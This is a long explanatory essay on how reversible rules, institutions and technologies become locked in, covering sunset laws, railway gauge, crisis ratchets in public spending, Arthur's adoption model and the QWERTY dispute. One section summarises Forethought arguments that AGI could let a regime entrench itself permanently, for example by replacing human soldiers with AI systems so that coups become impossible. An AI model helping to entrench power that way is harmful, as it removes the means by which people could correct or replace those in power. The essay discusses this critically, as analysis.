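# Why reversible arrangements tend to lose to irreversible ones

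## What makes an arrangement reversible?

In 1913, Congress gave the Federal Reserve Banks, the regional arms of the US central bank, twenty-year charters. In 1927, with seven years left, Congress made the charters perpetual, as Richardson, Park and colleagues recount in *McFadden Act of 1927*.

Many other rules, technologies and institutions have started out temporary, or at least easy to undo, and ended up permanent. The reverse seems rarer. Several fields have studied whether this is a real tendency or just a set of striking stories, each with its own vocabulary. Economists study technical standards that users seem to keep even when better ones exist. Political scientists study government programmes that create groups that defend them. Lawyers argue about how far one legislature may bind the next. A smaller group, who write about the long-term future, worry that some regime or set of values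 could last as long as civilisation does. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because companies and governments are giving AI systems jobs that they may later want to take back.

An arrangement (a rule, institution or technology) is reversible if the people who use or oversee it can end or replace it without more expense, effort or disruption than they can bear. It is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would require more of these than anyone is likely to accept. Most arrangements fall somewhere in between.

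Scientists tend to use the words "reversible" and "irreversible" vaguely. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) screened 996 articles, found 91 that made substantive use of the terms, and reported that about three quarters of these never defined them. They also found two different meanings. Some researchers call a change irreversible if it can't be undone on timescales people care about, though it might reverse over millennia. Others mean that it can never be reversed, as with extinction. A more basic difficulty is that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Irreversibility* (2010). A plain yes or no is therefore not much use, and it helps to break the question into four.

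### Four tests

The authority test is about who can undo the arrangement: one person, a legislature, a group that would have to act together, or nobody. The cost test is about the money, effort and disruption needed to undo it. The time test is about how long undoing it takes once the decision is made. The restoration test is about whether the earlier situation can come back afterwards.

An expiry clause, also called a sunset clause, ends a law or institution on a set date unless someone renews it. In 1994 the US Congress banned certain assault weapons and included a clause ending the ban after ten years. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) records that there were proposals to make the ban permanent, but Congress let it lapse. Congress could have repealed the ban earlier, but ending it at ten years required no action, while keeping it required a new act. Everyone knew the date in advance.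 The statute book returned to its earlier state overnight, but this did not undo what people had done or given up because of the ban.

Railway gauge, the distance between the two rails, is harder to classify. By the 1880s most American railroads used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, but the South used five feet, so trains could not run through from one network to the other. Companies refitted cars where the gauges met or laid a third rail. Then, over two days in 1886, the southern railroads converted 13,000 miles of track. Gross (2019) examines this conversion in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*.

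No single company had the authority to make this change, since a railroad that switched gauge alone would have cut itself off from its southern neighbours. The companies were colluding at the time, and Gross argues that the collusion may have made the change possible. Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad* includes among the costs both labour (the Illinois Central hired 3,000 men for its southern line) and the revenue that companies lost while trains stood still. Crews could in principle have moved the rails back. But Gross finds that a large share of the freight shifted from steamships to railroads after the change, and no one could have been sure that moving the rails back would return the freight to steamships.

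Finland's railways still use a gauge of about five feet. In September 2026 the Finnish government authorised €46 million, allowing planning to begin on extending European-gauge traffic to Oulu and Rovaniemi. According to Saarela (2026), in *Rail Nordican edistäminen pääsee hyvin alkuun*, the extension could be in place in the 2030s if everything goes well. The two projects differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but a change of nearly the same few inches took a weekend's work in one place and may take a decade or more in another. How reversible a gauge is seems to depend on its setting, including its owners and traffic, rather than on the gauge itself.

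Suppose someone puts a file on a public website and regrets it. The publisher has every right to delete it, and doing so takes a minute and costs nothing, but it removes only the publisher's own copy. Nobody has authority over all the copies that strangers have downloaded, and there is no clear point at which to stop searching for them. Sunstein (2018) notes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that sometimes outsiders can never know whether a repair was good enough. Here, even a publisher who recovered every copy would have no way of knowing it.

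An arrangement can do well on three of the tests and still be permanent for practical purposes because of the fourth. The results can also change over time, so they need a date. The technology theorist David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can change a technology easily when it is young but do not yet know what to change, and that by the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. His example was the car, which was easy to redesign in 1908, when nobody could foresee its effect on the air. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that the damage is small and they can clear it up fast. The four tests don't cover whether anyone would notice that there is something to undo, so that is a further condition.

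Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, points out a problem with the advice to pick the most correctable path. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate what it would cost to monitor or correct it either, so the advice gave no guidance when it was needed. Croy adds that correctability costs money, and that developers cannot decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. This seems right, and it means that any judgment about whether a new arrangement is reversible is partly a guess. Croy does not think the guess is hopeless, because ignorance is rarely total. People could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than those of the car in 1908.

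### The arrangement and the rule for changing it

The authority test depends on a rule separate from the arrangement itself. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished primary rules, which govern what people must or may do, from secondary rules, which are about primary rules. One kind of secondary rule is the rule of change, by which a society adds, removes and modifies its other rules, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains. For example, a speed limit is a primary rule, and the procedure a council uses to alter it is a rule of change.

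The distinction between an arrangement's content and the rule for changing it also applies outside law. The southern railway gauge had a content, five feet, and an unwritten rule for changing it, that enough companies had to agree to move together. Publishing a file leaves its content unchanged but destroys the rule for changing it, because one person could alter or withdraw the file before publication and nobody can afterward.

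It matters whether people are fighting over a law or over the rule for changing it. A bad law that next year's parliament can repeal by simple majority may be a smaller commitment than a mild law that takes a two-thirds majority to change. The rule for changing a law also covers what happens when nobody acts. The original wording, reproduced in Chest of Books' *Federal Reserve Banks*, gave the Reserve Banks twenty years unless Congress dissolved them sooner. Under today's text, in govinfo's *Banks and Banking*, they continue until Congress dissolves them. Congress has the same power under both versions, and only the default changed. Gersen says that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their default rules, but he thinks the difference is very large in practice because it is so hard to get a legislature to do anything.

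Suber's *Paradox of Self-Amendment* treats the question of whether a rule for changing rules can govern its own change as a dilemma. If it can, a bare majority could use the rule to require a two-thirds vote for every later change. If it cannot, another rule has to govern it, and another has to govern that one, and so on. Legal systems mostly try to limit this problem without resolving it. American law has long denied legislatures the power to pass unrepealable statutes, but the US Constitution protects each state's equal vote in the Senate from the ordinary amendment procedure.

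### Path dependence, lock-in and entrenchment

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the sequence of earlier events, not only on present conditions. The standard railway gauge is the usual example. George Stephenson, the engineer of an early English railway, took the width from the coal tramways he knew, and other builders copied him. An outcome can be path dependent without being bad or hard to change.

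Switching cost is what a user, firm or state pays to move from one arrangement to another, such as the wages of those 3,000 men and the lost revenue. Lock-in is a state that a process no longer leaves by itself, even if an alternative would be better. High switching costs often cause it. Deliberate action can still change a locked-in process, as when the companies acted together to change the southern gauge.

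Writers on the long-term future object to stricter definitions, under which lock-in means that no one can get out. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, gives the example of rulers who could change a society at any time but never want to. The essay prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature is locked in once uncertainty about its long-run form drops sharply. This definition sets no threshold for the drop, and the essay accepts that lock-in then becomes little more than a high degree of predictable path dependence. The "by itself" definition is easier to apply to gauges and statutes, but the example of the rulers shows that people can have the authority to undo something with no prospect that they will.

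Entrenchment means making an arrangement harder to change than it was at the start, whether by design or as a side effect. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal from functional entrenchment. Formal entrenchment alters the rules for changing the arrangement, for example by requiring a supermajority for repeal. Functional entrenchment leaves those rules alone and changes the politics around the arrangement. In their hypothetical example, a coalition that wants to protect its climate policy could seek a constitutional amendment, or it could create tradeable emissions permits, whose holders would then fight to keep the scheme. They also cite Social Security, the US public pension, which has no legal protection from repeal but created a large group of people with a strong reason to defend it.

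Long life alone does not prove that an arrangement is entrenched or irreversible. Levinson and Sachs point out that laws against homicide have also lasted a long time, but nobody would call them entrenched, because majorities still want them. They allow that Social Security may have lasted for the same reason.

### Three claims in one

The statement that reversible arrangements tend to lose to irreversible ones combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

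The persistence claim is that irreversible arrangements last longer once they exist. This is partly true by definition, since things that are hard to end will end less often. It is also partly empirical, because a popular law that any majority could repeal may last longer than an unpopular treaty that takes ten governments to undo. Testing the claim requires the lifespans of comparable arrangements, measured from their founding and including those that have ended.

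Evidence that people choose irreversible arrangements over reversible ones has to come from occasions when both were on offer, and that evidence is mixed. In the First Congress, members debated whether the Impost Act, a revenue law, should have an end date. Some thought it unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block a repeal. James Madison's proposal for an end date won. Gersen, who describes this debate, also reports that an overwhelming portion of the legislation Congress enacts is temporary, which is hard to reconcile with the view that legislators simply prefer permanence.

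The conversion claim is that reversible arrangements turn into irreversible ones, as the Reserve Banks' charters arguably did. To test it, a researcher would have to follow a whole group of arrangements that began as reversible and count how many became irreversible, how many ended on schedule, and how many stayed as they were. The researcher would also have to count arrangements that were meant to be permanent but became easy to drop.

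"Tend to" is a claim about frequency, so examples cannot settle it, however many there are. The US assault weapons ban lapsed in 2004, but in March 2006 Congress renewed most of the expiring provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counter-terrorism law it had passed after the attacks of September 2001. These two cases support opposite conclusions about whether temporary laws last. Finding out which outcome is more common would require counting all the temporary laws that reached their expiry dates.

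The four literatures differ in how many cases they can count. Legal scholars can count statutes and renewals, and political scientists can count programmes. Economists have fewer cases because changes of standard as large as the one in 1886 are rare. Those who write about the very long term have almost nothing to count because the regimes they worry about do not exist yet, so they have to argue from mechanisms.

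## Why would permanent arrangements accumulate even if nobody preferred them?

In the simplest mechanism, reversible arrangements become irreversible more often than irreversible ones become reversible. The irreversible ones then accumulate, even if nobody wants this or notices it. A fish trap fills up in the same way because it is easier to enter than to leave, although no fish prefers it to the river.

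A hypothetical country starts with 1,000 arrangements, all reversible. Each year 2% of the reversible ones become permanent, and people undo 0.1% of the permanent ones. After one year 20 are permanent, and after fifty years about 620 are. The share keeps rising until the number becoming permanent each year equals the number that people undo. If p is the permanent share, that happens when 0.02 × (1 − p) = 0.001 × p, so p = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001), or about 95%.

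The 95% share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, but how fast the share gets there depends on their size. If both rates were ten times smaller, the share would still approach 95%, but after fifty years it would be below 10%. A filter could therefore exist but work too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime. Good and bad rules accumulate equally fast if they are equally hard to leave.

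The same thing can happen when a single decision keeps coming up. Suppose a developer asks a family every year to sell a meadow for building. Each year there is a 10% chance that they agree, and a sale is final. The chance that they have sold within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though they were nine times as likely to refuse as to agree each time they were asked.

This assumes that the chance of selling stays at 10% each year, even after earlier refusals. If the family's resolve hardened and the chance halved each year, the total would never reach 19%. If the 10% instead meant that one family in ten would sell when first asked and the other nine would never sell, the total would stay at 10%.

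Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply similar reasoning to whole societies in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that if a society has a fixed probability each year of entering a stable state, we should expect it to end up in one eventually. If nobody ever undoes a stable state, this is the filter with its second rate set to zero, and any first rate above zero is enough. But a fixed probability is a strong assumption here, for the same reason as with the meadow.

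### Short terms that secure longer ones

Finnveden and his co-authors define lock-in by a sharp drop in uncertainty, roughly that of a very well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid Ord's definition because it requires deciding whose ability to make the change counts, which is difficult if someone has created beings that don't want to make it. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix today's best guess from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to argument.

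On this definition, the decisive moment can come well before any arrangement is permanent. The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for Forethought in 2025, called this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders of a world government can be fairly sure of only ten years in power. They use those years to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on.

The argument depends on each term being enough to secure a longer one. If each term secured only half its own length, the leaders would be out within twenty years. If each secured another ten years, they would face a renewal every decade, and with a 90% chance of success each time they would more likely than not have lost power by year seventy. If each term secured one twice as long, renewals would become rarer. Starting with a ten-year term, ten terms would cover 10,230 years with only nine renewals, so at the same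 90% the leaders would have a 39% chance of lasting that long. Their chance of staying in power would still fall towards zero with further renewals, unless the risk at each one shrank as well.

Past rulers have not made their regimes permanent. Finnveden and his co-authors cite Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years, and say regimes have fallen to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology and internal rebellion, among other causes. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could remove most of these threats. For example, AI systems need not die, and a regime that relied on them instead of human soldiers would not face a military coup.

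It is unclear how much each cause matters. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Anders Sandberg, however, found that the average dictator would have held power for only four more years without ageing. If Sandberg is right, ending ageing alone would not give many rulers a second twenty years in power.

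MacAskill answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable until the ball settles. But the ball settles because friction slows it down, so the analogy helps only if something slows history in the same way. His candidates include an end to major inventions, a single dominant power, and leaders who live indefinitely, all of which are forecasts.

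Leaders would not need to plan any of this from the start. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that an institution could first secure enough stability to last a few decades, then a few centuries, learning as it went. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill applies the same idea to a better purpose, reaching "viatopia", his word for a society on track to a near-best outcome. People could agree to a short period of reflection, such as a constitution that lasts a year or a one-month pause in AI development, and extend it whenever they needed more time. This works only if a little reflection makes people want more, which seems plausible for some people and not for others.

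### What the two rates leave out

Nobody has measured the two rates for institutions in general, but there is a count of endings for US government agencies. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62% of the agencies created since 1946 had ceased to exist by 1997. Even if all of them had dated from 1946, they would have ended at a rate of nearly 2% a year, far above 0.1%, and since many were younger the real rate must have been higher. Changes of political power were one of the main causes, because an agency is in more danger when its opponents take office.

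Herbert Kaufman's earlier count, published in 1976, gave a very different impression, with only 15% of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 having disappeared by 1973. Part of the difference is probably that Kaufman began with existing agencies, a selection he admitted was biased, while Lewis began with new ones, which seem to be at particular risk. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency is most at risk about five years after its founding, and argued that politicians have to learn about an agency before they decide to end it. A filter with the same rates every year leaves out this change in risk with age.

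An agency's functions can continue after the agency ends. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, which puts Lewis's figure for agencies that ended at 251 of 426, or 59%, notes that many had passed their functions to other bodies. The Council on Economic Policy, founded in 1973, was part of the Economic Policy Board a year later. The rate therefore depends on whether one counts organisations or functions, and functions may well last longer.

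The invented country also gained no new arrangements. If its stock grew by 3% a year and all the new ones were reversible, the permanent share would settle at about 39% instead of 95%, although the number of permanent arrangements would still be growing. It had no crises either. Rigid arrangements may be more likely than flexible ones to break under strain, as regimes do in wars and revolutions. If a crisis every fifty years made half of the permanent arrangements reversible again, the permanent share would swing between roughly 38% just after a crisis and 75% just before the next. So modest changes to the assumptions can remove most of the effect.

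The arrangements we see today are the ones that survived, and this alone can leave us with mostly permanent ones. In another invented case, a government founds 100 temporary bodies and 20 permanent ones. Each year 5% of the temporary bodies and 1% of the permanent ones close. After fifty years, about 8 temporary bodies and 12 permanent ones are left. Five out of six bodies were temporary at the start, and no temporary body closed because of a permanent one, so a visitor would be wrong to conclude that the government had preferred permanence or that permanent bodies had outcompeted temporary ones. The surviving mix is real evidence that permanent bodies last longer, but weak evidence for anything else.

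### The crisis ratchet

Crises may also make arrangements stick, and the best-known claim of this kind is about public spending. British government spending grew from 9% of gross national product in 1890 to 37% in 1955. It peaked around wars, then fell back, but to a higher level than before. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, Peacock and Wiseman (1961) attributed this pattern to a "displacement effect". They argued that in quiet times, the taxes people will tolerate limit spending, even if they would like more public services. In a war, people accept taxes they would otherwise have refused, and they go on accepting them afterwards because it is easier to keep a tax than to introduce one. The government can then pay for things it already wanted to do.

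Population growth and rising prices did not account for the pattern of peaks and plateaus, which remained after war pensions, interest on war debt and even peacetime defence were excluded.

Peacock and Wiseman did not think the effect was inevitable. In *Government Expenditure by Economic and Functional Categories* (1961), a chapter of the same book, they could find no observable permanent rise in the government's share after the Napoleonic Wars. They say falling interest payments on the war debt may have hidden a rise in other spending, but they also give a political reason. Gladstone and others thought governments should reduce their spending, and they saw the danger that wartime budgets would outlast the war. This belief lost its hold from the 1880s, and later war taxes were more likely to stay. The purchase tax, introduced as a "temporary" expedient in the Second World War, outlasted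 it. If Peacock and Wiseman are right, how quickly people undid wartime measures depended on whether anyone in power was trying to undo them, and that changed within a few generations.

The economist Robert Higgs made a related argument about the United States in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which he has summarised for Econlib. He argued that governments reversed much of their wartime growth but never all of it, so each crisis left them permanently larger. For example, New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War, and the Securities and Exchange Commission from the Depression.

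A table in Higgs's own article shows that government spending also grew a great deal for reasons other than war. Between 1913 and 1920 British government spending doubled from 12.7% to 26.2% of GDP, while in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, it rose only from 10.4% to 10.9%. But by 1980 Sweden had reached 60.1% and Britain 43.0%. Higgs allows for slower causes, such as industrialisation and wider voting rights, and these must explain most of the growth in Sweden.

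Later tests have supported some of the jumps but not others. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined US federal spending since 1800 and found apparent ratchets at the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After allowing for war-related spending and for how each year's figure depends on earlier ones, Holcombe could clearly identify ratchets only at the First World War and the Depression. Both were closely tied to a change in the underlying growth rate. Henry and Olekalns (2010), in *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, found four breaks in British figures going back to 1836, two of which coincided with major upheavals. Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, used 177 years of British data and 207 years of Swedish data. They found a clear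 jump in Britain around the First World War, but the jump after the Second appears only if the trend already under way is ignored.

Another version of the ratchet concerns ordinary recessions, with the government's share rising in bad years and not falling all the way back in good ones. Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2004), in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, found this pattern in rich countries between 1975 and 1998 and thought it explained part of the growth in spending. Durevall and Henrekson found no consistent sign of it in either country they studied. In Britain after 1948 they found a lopsided response large enough to account for about 70% of the rise in the spending share up to 1984, but it came from spending that grew fast in good years, whereas a crisis ratchet is supposed to raise the share in bad ones.

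The evidence that the Second World War had a ratchet effect is stronger for American taxes and transfers (payments such as pensions and benefits) than for total spending. Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori (2016), in *Political Economy of Redistribution in the United States*, found a substantial ratchet in taxes and transfers. They argue that before the war, richer members of Congress had limited the redistribution that the typical voter wanted. The war raised taxes and made them easier to collect, and when defence spending fell, part of the money went to transfers. Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2024), in *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US*, report that tax revenue rose from 9.8% of GDP in 1941 to 17.3% in 1943, and was still 14.7% in 1946. They reran the test on the same data but separated booms from downturns. In booms, cuts in defence spending went with lasting increases in transfers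 and revenue. In downturns, increases in defence spending went with higher transfers and lower revenue, which they call a reverse ratchet. So the effect seems to have depended partly on the strong economic growth of the time.

In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs complains that critics treat the hypothesis as if it were only about government spending, when it also covers how many things governments try to control and their power to control them. This is a fair reply, since rent control costs the treasury little, but scope and power are harder to measure than spending. Young and Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, tried to measure scope as well as size in 70 countries from 1966 to 2010. Most of their estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and inflation and currency crises were followed by less regulation over the next ten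 years. But they studied economic crises, and the cases that started the argument were mostly wars.

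## How does a technology or standard become too costly to leave?

In the filter, an arrangement had the same chance of becoming permanent every year, but a technology's chance often depends on how many people already use it. A telephone network with a million subscribers is harder to abandon than one with fifty, and more attractive to new subscribers.

A technology can become hard to leave when each new adopter makes it more valuable to the next, which economists call increasing returns. Users may gain from connecting with each other or sharing parts, or makers may learn from experience and improve the product. In a survey of path dependence, the economic historian Puffert describes Robin Cowan's research on the light-water nuclear reactor, a submarine design that officials rushed into civilian use during the Cold War. Engineers gained so much experience with it that it remained the sensible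 choice for new plants, although Cowan thinks other designs might have been better with as much development.

### How a small lead can settle a market

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once, with no rule about which side of the road to drive on. At first drivers choose more or less at random. Once one side gets far enough ahead, the other becomes a bad choice, and soon everyone drives on the same side. Nobody could have predicted which side it would be, and there is no reason to think it is the better one.

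His formal model, which he published in a fuller version in 1989, has two technologies, A and B, that nobody owns. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Half of them, the R type, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S type, prefer B. In the version Puffert reproduces, an R adopter gets 10 from A and 8 from B before anyone has adopted either, and an S adopter gets 8 from A and 10 from B. Each technology's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it.

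At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B rises by one whenever an R arrives and falls by one whenever an S arrives. Since both are equally likely, the lead is a random walk, like a gambler's winnings from coin tosses, until it is large enough to outweigh taste. Suppose 50 people have chosen A and 29 have chosen B. The next S adopter would get 8 + 5 = 13 from A and 10 + 2.9 = 12.9 from B, so they would choose A. If only 49 had chosen A, the two would tie at 12.9, and the S adopter would presumably follow taste and choose B.

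Once A leads by 21, everybody chooses A, so the lead keeps growing and the market never comes back. A lead of 21 for B has the same effect in the other direction. Mathematicians call these two points absorbing barriers because a walk that reaches one stops there.

The chance that A takes the market is A's distance from the lower barrier divided by the distance between the barriers, or (x + 21)/42 when A leads by x. That is 50% from an even start and 31/42, or about 74%, from a lead of ten. From an even start, reaching a barrier takes 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions on average. A lead of ten is not unusual after a hundred adoptions, so luck among the early customers can strongly influence the outcome without settling it at once.

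The cost of reversing the outcome keeps growing afterwards. Just after A's lead reaches 21, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 would persuade an S adopter to choose B again. At a lead of 100, the subsidy would have to exceed 8. Arthur concludes that small subsidies cannot revive a technology that the market has excluded, but large ones may shift the whole market to it.

A technology doesn't become locked in if its payoffs fall as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once engineers have used up the best sites for dams. When one technology gets too far ahead, new adopters choose the other, so the two share the market and early luck stops mattering.

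This kind of lock-in can be harmless. Arthur mentions that a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral has hands that turn anticlockwise. Clockmakers gave up the anticlockwise convention after about 1550, and it's hard to see how anyone lost by the change.

### If one technology is harder to leave

Arthur's adopters never leave either technology, so the two are equally irreversible. Now suppose that people sometimes replace what they have, and that A's users switch less often than B's, perhaps because they have signed long contracts or stored their work in a format that only A can read. Suppose that each change in the lead therefore favours A 55% of the time instead of 50%, while the barriers stay where they were. Each technology's chance of reaching its barrier first comes from the formula for the "gambler's ruin", a problem about a gambler who bets until either the gambler or the opponent has no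 money left. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* applies the same mathematics to Arthur's original model.

| Where A starts | A's chance at even odds | A's chance at 55 to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 behind | 2% | 18% |
| 10 behind | 26% | 89% |
| Level | 50% | 98.5% |
| 10 ahead | 74% | 99.8% |

A barely noticeable advantage at each step becomes almost decisive over a few hundred steps. Even with only a 51 to 49 advantage at each step, A would take the market about 70% of the time from an even start, even if nobody preferred it.

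The numbers are invented, and each step might favour B instead if some buyers notice that A is hard to leave and avoid it for that reason. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether buyers can see, when they choose, how hard it will be to leave. This is easier to see in advance with a long contract than with ten years of files in an odd format.

### When the lead does not settle everything

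In *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008) changed Arthur's assumptions and found weaker lock-in. They replaced his two types of adopter with people whose tastes vary, most of whom only slightly prefer one technology, and switched off the increasing returns at various points in their simulations. Lock-in lasted only if some increasing returns continued. A technology with a large market share therefore stays locked in only if people still have a reason to choose what others have chosen.

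*A Diagnostic for Lock-in* (Kattuman and Lewis, 2007) uses a weaker kind of feedback, in which a technology's chance of gaining the next adopter equals its current share. This works like an urn that starts with one black ball and one white one. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of black balls eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 100%. So increasing returns can also preserve a divided market. The paper also shows that a firm with a large early lead needs less feedback to become dominant than a firm with a small one.

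People can settle on the worse technology even when they all have the same tastes. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and its value rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at only 4 but rises by 3 with every ten, so it would be better for everyone after the first thirty. The first adopter chooses A, because 10 is more than 4, and so does everyone after that. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, and B would have been worth 31 if people had adopted it instead.

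As Puffert explains their argument, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that an owner of B could sell it below cost to the first buyers and recover the money later. With these payoffs, the owner would have to give the first twenty adopters a total of 63 units to make B as attractive as A, and later adopters would gain far more than that. This seems a good answer wherever someone owns the better technology, can foresee that it will be better, and can afford the early losses. Arthur had assumed that nobody owned either technology and that adopters considered only what was best when they chose. The disagreement is therefore largely about which assumptions fit real markets.

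### The QWERTY keyboard

The most disputed example is the QWERTY keyboard, named for the first six letters on its top row. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that we use it because of events in the 1880s and 1890s.

Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, built a typewriter whose metal typebars jammed when a typist hit keys in quick succession. He spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and in 1873 the arms maker Remington took on the manufacturing. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, finds that the layout was about the best solution to the jamming that Sholes could have managed with his resources. But the problem was temporary, because other makers soon had machines without typebars. Some sold them with a more sensible keyboard, whose middle row contained ten letters that can spell over 70% of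 English words. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States.

David thinks touch typing entrenched Remington's keyboard layout. When touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, people taught and learned it on that layout. Offices wanted typewriters that the available typists could use, and learners wanted the layout most offices had. Few firms had a reason to train staff on another layout, since a trained typist could take the skill to another employer.

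By then manufacturers could change a machine's keyboard layout cheaply, but typists could not easily unlearn the one they knew. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without typebars therefore began to offer QWERTY as an option, without anyone judging which layout was better. This is the clearest example so far of a reversible arrangement, the machine's layout, losing to a less reversible one, the typist's training.

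David also thought the layout was a mistake. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a rival keyboard in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that the rival keyboard's greater speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. Their 1996 article in Reason, *Typing Errors*, describes a Navy report on fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak machines and raised their average speed from 32 to 56 words a minute in 83 hours. Eighteen others practised on QWERTY and improved by only 28%. However, the report measured the Dvorak group's improvement from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four, so the QWERTY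 typists' early progress counted as part of their starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that this change to the starting point alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. They also cite a later researcher, Earle Strong, who reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

Strong ran a better trial in the 1950s for the US General Services Administration. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak, and they needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds. He then trained them further alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. He concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

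Strong's trial is evidence against the Navy's result, but it also measures how much practice it takes to switch layouts. Typists who changed layouts had to practise for over a hundred hours to regain their old speed. The trial is weaker evidence about beginners, who have nothing to unlearn. Dvorak's own comparisons of beginners were poor because the pupils were of different ages, attended different schools and took different tests.

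It is uncertain how much faster Dvorak is than QWERTY for someone who has fully learned it. Kay reports that the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, while Puffert reports an estimate of about 10% from Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics. Kay argues that an advantage of a few per cent should be enough for a better product to win in an ordinary competitive market, so something must be blocking Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that the obstacle is the cost of retraining, and that it makes sense to stay with QWERTY if that cost is larger than the gain.

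Sceptics often ask why, if the Dvorak keyboard is better, no big employer has switched its typists to it. David (1999) replies in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* that this test is circular, because it assumes that markets would correct any failure. A firm's decision today also depends on its typists already knowing QWERTY, which is the very thing that needs explaining. David says that showing path dependence, unlike showing market failure, requires only showing that several stable outcomes were once possible and that whatever selected one of them had little to do with the consequences that now concern us.

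Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typists on other keyboards did well in public contests. In 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a rival machine, the Caligraph. This counts against the popular story that a single contest in 1888 settled which keyboard became standard. But Puffert points out that David's explanation relied on typing schools, and that Liebowitz and Margolis did not answer it. They argued that rival manufacturers could have offered their own training, but did not show that any did so in the 1890s.

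Time magazine reported that most typewriter manufacturers offered the Dvorak layout but had sold only 1,000 such machines, so a lack of supply was not what held it back. Computers have since removed the cost of new hardware, because anyone can change the layout in software, but few people have done it. The remaining obstacle is that typists would have to relearn how to type. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites a 2009 experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case of people staying with an inferior product and thought the danger existed mainly in the minds of theorists. It is difficult to know what to conclude from such laboratory tests, because the participants have not spent years getting used to the inferior product.

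The claim that QWERTY is a costly error now looks weak, but there is much better evidence that it is costly to leave, including the trial that critics of the claim cite most.

### Railway gauge

Railway gauge is a better test of lock-in than keyboard layout, because a train can't run on track of the wrong gauge, whereas an unfamiliar keyboard only slows a typist down.

George Stephenson carried over his tramway gauge to the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for railways in Britain, continental Europe and North America. His rivals for the contract had proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert thinks that if they had won, or if Stephenson had gained his experience on almost any other tramway, railways around the world might now look quite different. Engineers have mostly thought a wider gauge would be better.

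A railway's track gauge can outlast all of its original equipment. Track and wheels wear out at different times, and every replacement has to fit the parts that remain. To change gauge, a railway would have to replace all of its track and trains together, which railways almost never do.

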